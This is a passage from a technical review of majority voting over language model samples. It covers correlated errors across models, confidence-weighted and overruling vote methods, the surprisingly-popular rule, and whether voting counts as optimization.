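| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If turning reasoning on had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons are not fully independent, because both model sizes answered the same problems. The individual estimates are also imprecise, and four of the ten uncertainty intervals include zero, so the evidence comes from the consistent direction of the differences.

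With reasoning off, the smaller model still wrote out its working, using about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 5,300 with reasoning on. The comparison is therefore between fairly ordinary worked answers and much longer ones.

With reasoning on, the model solves many problems that it gets wrong with reasoning off, so its remaining errors come from harder problems, where wrong answers might cluster anyway. On MATH-500, the smaller model made at least two errors on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. To account for this, the study repeated the comparison using only problems on which both settings produced at least two wrong samples, leaving out AMC for the larger model because only seven problems qualified. The index was higher with reasoning in all nine remaining comparisons, by a median of 0.12.

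This control makes it unlikely that a different selection of problems explains the result. A preference for certain option letters doesn't explain it either, because the index also rose on mathematics problems that have no options. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that longer reasoning catches careless slips, which lead to varied wrong answers, but not misunderstandings, which lead to the same wrong answer every time.

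#### Why voting did not become less useful overall

If errors are more alike, voting should correct fewer of them. Results on MATH-500 seem at first to fit this. Voting among eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for four models with reasoning and 3.5 points for four without. Both groups include the same two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on in one group and off in the other. The remaining models are two Olmo-3 models that reason and two Gemma-3 models that don't.

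But the models with reasoning had far fewer errors to correct. Out of 1,000 single answers, they got about 43 wrong, of which voting corrected 11, while the models without reasoning got about 137 wrong, of which voting corrected 35. Averaged over the models in each group, voting removed 25.0% of errors with reasoning and 24.9% without. The shares were also similar within each Qwen3 model, at 31% with reasoning and 32% without for the smaller one, and 29% and 30% for the larger.

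Two effects seem to have offset each other. How errors are distributed matters mainly on problems where the model is usually wrong, because a correct answer with more than half the votes wins regardless. Across the ten Qwen3 comparisons, turning reasoning on reduced the average share of problems where fewer than half the samples were correct from 36.9% to 13.6%. On AIME, the smaller model's share fell from 80% to 17%.

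Voting probably became less effective on the difficult problems that remained. When only one to three of the eight samples were correct, the correct answer won 9.8% of the time for models with reasoning and 14.4% for those without. This difference could be chance, because reasoning had solved so many problems that few of this kind were left. Weighting the votes by various confidence signals did not recover the loss.

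The near-perfect balance on MATH-500 did not hold on the other four benchmarks combined, where voting removed 16.3% of errors when models reasoned and 9.1% when they did not. All these figures come from votes among eight samples, and larger votes might show a different balance.

### When different models make the same mistake

Using several models instead of one resembles an older idea from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers proposed having separate teams write the same safety-critical program, then choosing each output by a vote among the versions. They hoped the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defense program from the same specification, and the researchers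 ran each version on a million test cases.

The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, far more than independent failures would have produced, and on a few cases eight did. The experiment showed that engineers could not calculate the reliability of a vote among programs by multiplying the programs' individual failure rates, because some inputs were hard for everyone. It did not show that such voting was useless.

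Language models have more in common than those students did, because companies train them on overlapping data with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered incorrectly and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

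| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models' errors matched more often if the models came from the same company or shared an architecture. Even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these connections, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched. A user who combines the best models from different companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

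The comparison with random choice overstates how much the models have in common, because it assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Two students who had never met would also choose the same plausible wrong option more often than chance. But matching errors affect the vote in the same way whatever their cause.

Faulty questions add to the apparent overlap. Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Seven questions are far too few to explain the overlap in general, but they show that near-unanimous disagreement with the key may point to an error in the test. Faulty questions may inflate the overlap more for accurate models, because they make up a larger share of those models'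 "wrong" answers.

Tan and colleagues found seemingly little overlap between models' errors, with only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors also being consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result because they looked only at cases where both models were wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues included questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly or inconsistently. For example, if a second model is wrong on 20% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap is 60% by Kim and colleagues' measure, but only 12% of the first model's errors recur in the second.

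Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, using a stricter baseline than random choice. Under this baseline, each Claude model keeps its overall preference for certain answer letters, but its errors on particular questions are unrelated to GPT-4.1's.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
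| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically clear for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, and the numbers are small in every row. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions. Based on these figures, between 21% and 45% of those shared answers were wrong.

### A vote among fifteen models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested how shared errors affect an actual vote. They gave 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models and took a majority vote, with one answer per model. The vote got 84.3% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model, got 90.5%.

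The vote answered about 257 questions correctly, and Gemini alone answered 276. The vote must have overruled Gemini on at least 19 questions where Gemini was right. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes.

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and its accuracy was almost ten points above the average for all 15, which was 74.6%. It would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But shared errors severely limited its accuracy. If the 15 models were independent and each had a 74.6% chance of being right on every question, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

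The result also depends on which models voted. The weakest model was right only 57.7% of the time, but its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The study didn't report a vote among only the four or five best models, so its results can't separate the effect of shared errors from the effect of giving weak models equal votes.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group as a whole knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 programs guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. Of the ten that the fewest models got right, two referred to a document the models had not seen, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data.

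### When variety changes the winner

The usual reply to all this is that a vote should draw on different models, or at least different prompts. Whether that works can be stated exactly. Suppose source m, a model with a particular prompt, supplies a fraction wₘ of the votes and gives answer a with probability pₘ(a). With enough samples, the correct answer c beats a wrong answer b if

Σₘ wₘ [pₘ(c) − pₘ(b)] > 0.

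In the bakery problem, the correct answer is 48. Suppose every available model gives a particular wrong answer more often than 48, and all other answers are rare. The weighted sum of the models' margins between these two answers decides which one wins.

| Source of the votes | 48 (correct) | 36 | 60 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 45% | 0% | 36 |
| Model Y | 35% | 0% | 45% | 60 |
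| Model Z | 35% | 45% | 0% | 36 |
| X and Y, half each | 32.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 48 |
| X and Z, half each | 32.5% | 45% | 0% | 36 |

Models X and Y each fail alone, but a vote over their combined samples finds the correct answer because they make different mistakes. Combining X with Z still gives the wrong answer because both make the same mistake, no matter how many samples the user draws or which companies built the models.

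A mixture can also lose a correct answer. If one model favors the correct answer, 48, over 36 by 10 points and another favors 36 over 48 by 30 points, an equal mixture returns 36. This can happen whenever a strong model is combined with weaker ones that strongly favor the same wrong answer, and it would explain how Gemini could be outvoted on questions of Colombian law.

Diversity alone is a poor guide to which models to combine. A 2026 audit by D. Kim, which Zhang and colleagues cite, compared groups of models while controlling for their abilities. The gain from voting was consistently related to how often the models failed together, but not to their measured diversity. Two models may differ in style, length and method and still choose the same wrong answer.

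#### Different prompts

Changing the prompt can change which answer a single model gives most often. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed Ding's data on questions for which GPT-4.1-mini had produced at least two sets of 50 samples under nominally similar conditions, using prompts that people had written themselves. The most common answer differed between sets on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even when at least 98% of the samples in a set of GPQA responses agreed, the most common answer changed 17% of the time. Near-unanimity under one prompt therefore does not guarantee the same winner under another, although other differences between the sets may have contributed to the changes.

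Changing the winning answer helps only if the new answer is right. About 69% of GPT-4.1-mini's AIME votes were wrong, so many of the changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another. That may be why varied prompts raised coverage in the experiments described earlier without consistently improving votes.

Other errors persist when the prompt changes. Ding looked for GPQA questions on which at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed but no more than 30% were correct. At least one person got this result on 50% of the questions, and everyone who ran the question got it on 28%. Pooling prompts could remove some of the wrong majorities that only certain people got, but not those that everyone got. The 28% would probably fall with more prompts, since only two or three people ran the typical question.

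Newer models also tend to repeat their errors when someone rewords a question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes a separate 2026 study by Zhang and others, who tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models got about nine in ten right, but they repeated 60% of their errors in at least 80% of the reworded versions. Of those repeated errors, 78% were identical in every version. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

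#### Different option orders

Reordering the options is a more targeted form of variety, because it removes one known cause of false agreement. Suppose a model picks the third option in 60% of its samples, regardless of its content. In the other 40%, it chooses based on content, picking the correct answer half the time and each of the three wrong ones a sixth of the time. If a wrong answer is listed third, it gets about 67% of the votes and the correct answer gets 20%.

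If the options are shuffled randomly for each sample, the 60% is split equally among the four answers, 15% each. The correct answer now has 35% and each wrong one about 22%, so a vote over many samples returns the correct answer. Shuffling doesn't add to the model's knowledge, but it stops the model's preference for the third position from favoring one particular answer.

Shuffling the answer options can't remove a model's preference for the content of a wrong answer. Bradley used random orders throughout, and GPT-4o still chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time on three questions. Averaging over every possible order would not change the majority answer on those questions.

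## Weighting or overruling the vote with the model's own signals

Another approach looks within the samples for signs that the most common answer is wrong, rather than changing the models, prompts or option order to change which answers enter the vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured the most this could improve accuracy. Three open reasoning models answered 150 competition mathematics questions, with a vote among 16 samples each time. The votes were right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples 43% of the time, so always choosing it would have raised accuracy to 87.7%.

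### Giving votes different weights

A weighted vote counts some samples more than others. If sample i has weight wᵢ, the vote returns

â = arg max over a of Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a).

Equal weights give the ordinary plurality vote. Suppose ten new samples for the bakery problem, whose correct answer is 48, favor the wrong answer by one vote.

| Final answer | Votes | Weights | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
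| 36 | 5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 48 (correct) | 4 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 51 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The weighted vote returns 48. Five samples answered 36 and four answered 48, but the samples for 48 have an average weight 1.4 times that of the samples for 36, and any ratio above 1.25 was enough for 48 to win. If the split had been six to three, the ratio would have had to exceed 2, so 36 would have won with the same average weights.

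In a weighted vote, a signal can rank every correct sample above every wrong one and still not change the result. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four samples share a wrong answer, each with weight 1, and one correct sample has weight 2. The wrong answer wins by four to two.

Drawing more samples does not remove this obstacle, because the weighted vote converges to the answer with the largest product p(a) · w̄(a), where p(a) is the probability that the model answers a and w̄(a) is the average weight of samples that end on a. If the model answers 36 with a probability of 40% and the correct answer, 48, with a probability of 25%, then 48 wins in the long run only if its samples have an average weight more than 1.6 times that of the samples for 36.

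### Where the weights come from

The first kind of signal comes from the token probabilities. One version takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of all m tokens in a response, (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m), so that a long response doesn't score lower just for having more tokens. Another uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many.

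*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score, the average of −log p over the k most probable tokens at each step. It is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. Since a response can have a high average despite one low-confidence passage, Fu and colleagues also score just the end of a response or just its least confident stretch.

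A second kind of signal comes from prompting the model, after it finishes a response, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, or as 0 or 1. The P(True) method uses the 0-or-1 prompt but records the probability the model assigns to the token 1, which gives a finer scale than the reply itself.

Length is the simplest signal. Longer responses tend to be wrong more often, and *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible reasons. A model may get stuck and repeat itself, and more steps give more chances for error. A common training algorithm also divides the penalty for a wrong response by its length, so each token of a long wrong response is penalized less.

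These signals are often better at identifying hard questions than wrong samples. Zhou and colleagues found this for all four token-based measures they tested on each of five models. Only identifying wrong samples helps a vote, because a score that is low for every sample on a hard question doesn't favor any answer. Response length has the same weakness. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, length separated right from wrong responses with a score of up to 97% on one mathematics benchmark, where guessing would score 50%, but much of this came from harder problems having longer responses. Counting words such as "wait" and "perhaps" scored 81% for one model on MATH-500, but 47% after adjusting for length.

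### Confidence-informed self-consistency

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe a weighted vote that works as follows:

1. Draw the samples as usual.
2. Ask the model to rate each of its responses, and record a confidence cᵢ, for example by P(True).
3. Convert the confidences into weights, wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T).
4. Add up the weights for each answer and return the answer with the highest total.

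T controls how strongly differences in confidence affect the weights and is separate from the sampling temperature. Confidences of 0.98 and 0.90 give almost equal weights at T = 1, but at T = 0.05 the first weight is about five times the second. A very high T gives the plain vote, and a T near zero selects the single most confident sample. Step 2 adds little computation, because the model reads about 20 extra tokens and writes one.

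Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on about 17,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. P(True) worked best as a weight. With ten samples, the weighted vote was as accurate on average as a plain vote with 18.6 samples, so it needed 46% fewer samples.

That saving corresponds to only a small gain in accuracy, because the accuracy of plain voting soon levels off. The gains below are relative to the accuracy of a plain vote, so a gain of 1.1% would raise 70% accuracy to about 70.8%.

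| How the P(True) score is used | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Return the most confident sample | −1.9% | −4.5% |
| Break ties in the plain vote | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| Weight every vote | +1.6% | +1.1% |

Most of the benefit came from breaking ties, which are common in small votes. Confidence was a poor replacement for voting, because a correct response had a higher P(True) score than a wrong response to the same question only 62% of the time. The best-calibrated signal, a rating of 0 or 1, produced the smallest gains. Ratings can match average accuracy while being nearly the same for all responses to one question, which doesn't help choose between them.

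The method also uses a little outside information if T is chosen by accuracy on questions with known answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model on a tenth of the questions. Weighting by the raw P(True) scores without tuning gained 0.8% with ten samples and 0.4% with 30. Tuning raised the gains to 1.1% and 0.9%.

### Why another test found no reliable gain

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports less favorable results for seven weighting methods. Six used a single signal each: a probe of the model's confidence, token entropy, answer probability, length, agreement, or hedging words. The seventh combined all six with weights learned on MATH-500. The paper tested each method with eight models on five benchmarks, for 280 combinations in total, and every vote had eight samples.

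None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of 65,576 cases. In the remaining 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

The lack of significant results is limited evidence that weighting doesn't help. On a benchmark of 500 problems, changing 1.5% of the answers means changing seven or eight. Even if all eight changes corrected errors, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.008, while the correction for multiple comparisons requires the best of the 280 results to have p below 0.0002. The 98.5% and 56.3% figures are more useful because they show that the weights rarely changed an answer and were only slightly better than chance when they did. The average gain was 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on AIME.

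| | Taubenfeld and colleagues | The 280 combinations | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, without a long reasoning phase | Eight, half of them with long reasoning | Five, all with long reasoning |
| Questions | About 17,000 | 1,171 | About 320 |
| Samples per vote | 5 or 10 | 8 | 512 |
| Use of the signal | Weights with a tuned T | Weights | Weights, with or without filtering |
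| Statistics | One pooled estimate | 280 separate tests | Averages over repeated draws |
| Average gain | 1.0 point with ten samples | 0.15 to 0.61 points | 0 to 0.2 points from weights, 0.9 to 1.6 with the strictest filter |

The three sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A gain of one point is easy to detect in 150,000 pairs of questions and models, but not in 500 problems. Taubenfeld and colleagues' confidence interval, from 0.96 to 1.10 points, is probably too narrow because they treat one question answered by nine models as nine separate questions. Still, the gain appeared with almost every model and dataset.

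Fu and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary weights have almost no effect on accuracy in a large vote. Plain voting and weighting by average confidence both scored 83.0%. Accuracy rose to 83.9% when only the most confident 10% of samples voted, and to as much as 84.6% when the researchers measured confidence near the end of the response. The 280-combination test did not cover such filters, so it doesn't contradict this gain.

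Filtering is riskier than weighting. When confidence was measured on the least confident stretch of each response, filtering raised accuracy in 12 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7. Fu and colleagues' best-known result is an increase from 97.0% to 99.9% with GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem. On another competition, the same filter lowered the same model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model is most confident in a wrong answer.

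Confidence has been more dependable for saving computation. Zhou and colleagues used it early in each response to decide how many samples a question needed, and late in each response to weight the votes. Their method used 17.6% as many tokens as a fixed vote among 256 samples and scored 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for the fixed vote. The savings came from the early decision, while the benefit of the weights varied between models.

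Whether a signal counts for or against an answer can depend on the model and its settings. When the six signals in the 280-combination study were combined with learned weights, a high probability for the answer tokens counted for Qwen3-8B's answer with its long reasoning phase off, but against it with the phase on. This reversal did not occur with the larger Qwen3-32B. Long reasoning may settle a model's answer before the model writes it down, and the probability would then measure how firmly the answer was settled.

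### Overruling the majority

Some methods keep the majority answer unless they find enough evidence for another, rather than adjusting every vote. The number of wrong answers they correct, minus the number of correct answers they replace with wrong ones, determines the change in accuracy.

Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, compare the two most common answers among 24 samples. The same model then produces two more sets of responses. In one set, it first states in a sentence what the question asks. In the other, it solves the problem again with one of the competing interpretations as a hypothesis. The leading answer has b₁, f₁ and g₁ votes in the three sets, and the runner-up has b₂, f₂ and g₂. The method returns the runner-up if

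ln[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f · ln[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g · ln[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)] > 0.

Here r_f and r_g are the fractions of attempts in the two new sets that ended on either of the two answers. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the wrong answer led the original vote by 18 to 4, but the correct one led by 13 to 8 and 4 to 0 in the new sets. If both fractions are 1, the sum is −1.34 + 0.44 + 1.61 = 0.72, so the correct answer wins. The four votes in the last set outweigh the original lead of 14 because the formula compares ratios and doesn't give more weight to sets with more votes.

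Cai and colleagues tested three models on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Majorities overruled | Repaired | Spoiled | One wrong answer for another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Phi-4 | 35 | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 168 | 78 | 35 | 55 |

The net gain was 43 correct answers in 6,267, or 0.7 percentage points, with 30 of them from Llama. The method also required many more responses than the vote it improved on. A larger plain vote may not have matched it, since 56 samples did no better than 24 on GSM8K, but Cai and colleagues did not compare the methods with equal compute. Most of their other attempts made results worse, including asking the model to review its answers and ranking responses by the model's internal activations.

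Length can overrule a majority too. Parascandolo and colleagues give each vote the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁ℓ)),

where ℓ is the response's length, measured in standard deviations above the average for the first question. The method starts with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1, so a response one standard deviation shorter than average has a weight of 0.73 and one that is equally far above average has 0.27. With these values, three short responses would outvote eight long ones. On each question, the method first adjusts w₀ and w₁ to separate responses that agree with the majority from those that don't, and then uses the new values to weight the votes on that same question. The next question starts from the adjusted values.

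Parascandolo and colleagues report better accuracy than plain voting and other weighting methods in tests on 11 models and eight datasets. But the adjustment treats the majority answer as correct, so wrong majorities distort its estimate of how length relates to correctness. The adjustment can work only if the majority is right often enough for this estimate to reflect the general relationship.

Ma and Zhang replaced the majority answer only if at least k of eight additional responses agreed on a different one, and they tested this rule with several sources of evidence. When the additional responses were more reasoning from the same model, the rule changed few answers at k = 5 or 6 and none at k = 7 or 8. This would be expected if the new responses come from much the same answer distribution as the original votes.

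Programs did better. The model wrote eight for each problem, and a computer ran them. When five had to agree to change the answer (k = 5), this repaired 2.81 answers per 100 and spoiled 0.67. With k = 6, it repaired 2.59 and spoiled none. When all eight had to agree, they changed the answer on only eight different questions, too few to judge how reliable unanimity is.

Running a program adds information from outside the samples, because the computer does the arithmetic or searches through the cases, and its result can differ from what the model would have written. Execution does not check whether the program represents the problem correctly. In the bakery problem, a program that wrongly multiplies 12 by three days will print 36 every time it runs. Ma and Zhang also did not isolate execution as the cause of the improvement. Writing a program may itself lead the model to approach the problem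 differently.

A second, more accurate model corrected as many as 9.04 answers per 100, but this does not justify combining the models. When the original votes came from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three models, a vote among the second model's eight responses alone was more accurate than the combination at every threshold. Ma and Zhang also found no clear gain from combining the two stronger models over using the better one alone.

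### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec and colleagues developed the "surprisingly popular" rule for human crowds. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will vote, and the rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the rule with a question to which 60% of people wrongly answer yes. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who answer yes expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg realize that many people will get it wrong, and predict 60% yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% yes. "No" is surprisingly popular because it gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 22%.

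The rule works here because people who know the answer also know about the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't expect to be wrong. The rule requires voters' predictions about others to depend on their own answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites as evidence an experiment that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would do it, and those who refused predicted 30%.

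Samples from one language model are a poor substitute for such a crowd, because they all draw on the same knowledge and no informed minority exists. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, therefore replaced the voters' predictions with the model's general tendency to produce a response r. The score for a question q is

τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?"),

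where the denominator is the probability of r after nothing but a question mark. Suppose a model is asked which Dutch city is the seat of government, and gives Amsterdam a probability of 50% and The Hague 30%. If their probabilities after a bare question mark are 0.1% and 0.01%, the scores are 500 and 3,000, and the correct answer, The Hague, wins.

Goel tested the score with versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the listed answer with the highest score improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over standard methods, and by up to 70 points in some categories, though not in all. The models are old, and the rule should suit this kind of question best. The test compared the probabilities of answers the benchmark supplied, so it involved no sampling or voting.

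The score corrects for answers that a model tends to give whatever the question, but not for mistakes caused by the question itself. In the bakery problem, the model answers 36 because it miscounts the days, not because 36 is generally more probable than 48, so there is no particular reason to expect that dividing by the two numbers' general probabilities would change the answer to 48.

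## Whether voting counts as optimization

A vote draws many responses and keeps one answer, much as an optimizer tries many options and keeps the best. Strong optimization of a flawed measure tends to find options that score well but are bad in ways the measure misses, and researchers have documented this problem in best-of-n with a reward model. If voting is the same kind of process, drawing more samples should carry the same risk. Whether voting counts as optimization depends partly on whether one defines optimization by how a process works, by how improbable its result is, or by how far it departs from a default.

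### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries explicit options, gets feedback on each one and outputs a single choice. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly proposes a solution and scores it, is a typical example. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path through the world, so every decision along the way matters.

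Voting is closer to selection, although it has only two of the five typical features listed below. It is not control, because a bad sample wastes computation but does no other harm.

| Feature of a typical selection process | Best-of-n with a reward model | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|
| It compares explicit options | Yes | Yes |
| It gets direct feedback on each option's quality | Yes, though the reward model can be wrong | No, only a count of matching answers |
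| An option's score is independent of the other options tried | Yes | No |
| Only the final output matters | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier results guide later attempts | No | No |

The third row shows the clearest difference between the two methods. A reward model gives a response the same rating whatever the other samples contain, whereas a vote scores an answer by how many samples give it. In the running example, if the sample that ended on 51 had ended on 36, the score for 36 would have risen from three to four, even though the three existing responses for 36 would not have changed.

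Demski mentions searches whose objective depends on their own earlier choices, but sets them aside as a strange case. The dependence in a vote is milder because earlier samples don't change how likely the model is to give each answer. The count is therefore a noisy measurement of a fixed probability, and with thousands of samples, any one of them hardly affects the score. Even a perfect measurement of that probability wouldn't show whether the answer is right.

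Both methods are limited because, as the last row shows, the fortieth sample comes from the same distribution as the first, whatever the first 39 contained. Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, and he considers it a weak optimizer because it makes only one pass. Natural selection achieves far more because the survivors reproduce and selection then acts on their offspring. A rule that stops a vote early doesn't remove the limit on voting, since it decides only whether to draw another sample, not what kind of response to try.

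### An explicit objective

Demski also quotes a narrower definition, from an essay on mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Under this definition, an optimizer searches internally for options that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs rather than the result it produces. People optimized the design of a bottle cap, and it keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

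The definition, read literally, includes a voting program. The options are the answers in the samples, the objective is the number of votes, and the program returns the option with the highest count. But any program that returns the largest number in a list also meets the definition, so it is easy to meet.

The test is more useful for identifying the objective. A voting program explicitly represents how popular each answer is, but not whether it is correct. Like the bottle cap, it often gives the right result because of choices people made. They trained the model well and chose a sensible procedure, but the program itself doesn't search for correct answers.

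Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, write this objective as a formula. They use the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model toward responses with a high self-reward, which is a score computed from the model alone. A vote approximately maximizes the self-reward

r(y) = Σ P(y′), summed over all responses y′ with the same final answer as y.

Majority voting favors the answer with the highest total probability under the model. Sharpening also includes training a model to produce such answers directly. If a retrained model always gave the original model's most probable answer on its first attempt, it would return the same answers as a very large vote, including the same mistakes, without running a search. Under the mesa-optimization definition, the voting program would be an optimizer and the retrained model might not be. Predicting errors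 therefore requires a measure based on results.

### How improbable the result is

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes such a measure. It requires a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a default distribution, which describes what would happen without optimization. The power of a process, in bits, is

log₂(1 / P),

where P is the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the top half earns one bit, and an outcome in the top thousandth earns about ten.

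A single sample is a natural default to compare a vote against. In the running example, the model answers 48 with a probability of 40% and 36 with 25%. If we rank answers by popularity, 48 comes first, and a single sample does equally well 40% of the time. Returning 48 therefore takes log₂(1/0.40), or 1.32 bits of optimization. Ranking answers by truth also gives 1.32 bits, because 48 is the only correct answer.

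The two rankings differ when the model's most likely answer is wrong. For example, a model might answer 36 40% of the time and 48, the correct answer, 25% of the time.

| Most probable answer | Answer from a very large vote | Power, ranked by popularity | Power, ranked by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (correct) | 48 | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 36 (wrong) | 36 | 1.32 bits | 0 bits |

Every possible answer is at least as good as a wrong one, so P is 1 in the bottom right cell and the power is zero. The vote selects for popularity equally well in both rows, but the answer it selects is correct only in the first row.

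A score of zero is worse than a single sample's average. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) extends the measure to uncertain outcomes by averaging over them. If 48 has a probability of 25%, a single sample scores two bits a quarter of the time, or 0.5 bits on average, while a large vote scores zero. If 48 has a probability of 40%, a single sample averages 0.53 bits, so the vote adds only about 0.79 bits. Even a process that optimizes nothing has a positive average score, because it sometimes gets a good outcome by chance.

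The result also depends heavily on the default. The table gives the power of returning the correct answer, 48, under several reasonable choices.

| Default | Chance of returning 48 | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Another very large vote | 100% | 0 bits |
| One sample | 40% | 1.32 bits |
| A random choice among the ten answers the model gives | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| A random whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 9.97 bits |
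| The greedy response, which ends in 36 | 0% | Infinite |

With random numbers as the default, the model and vote together have a power of almost ten bits. The model supplies 8.64 of them by making 48 a likely answer, and the vote supplies the other 1.32. Using one sample as the default isolates the vote's contribution. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter argues that choosing the default is essentially the whole problem, since it requires knowing how hard each outcome is to reach. The infinite value in the last row supports this concern, because it means only that greedy decoding never returns 48, not that 48 was hard to find.

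### How far a vote moves the model's answers

KL divergence avoids ranking the outcomes. It compares the distribution of answers that a selection rule returns, q, with the distribution of a single sample, p:

KL = Σₐ q(a) log[q(a)/p(a)].

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the rule favors answers that the model rarely gives. The derivation below uses only this definition and is not from a published source.

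1. Suppose a rule always returns the same answer a, so that q(a) = 1 and q is zero for every other answer.
2. Every term except the one for a disappears, and the sum becomes log[1/p(a)], or −log p(a).
3. This is smallest when p(a) is largest, which is when a is the mode.

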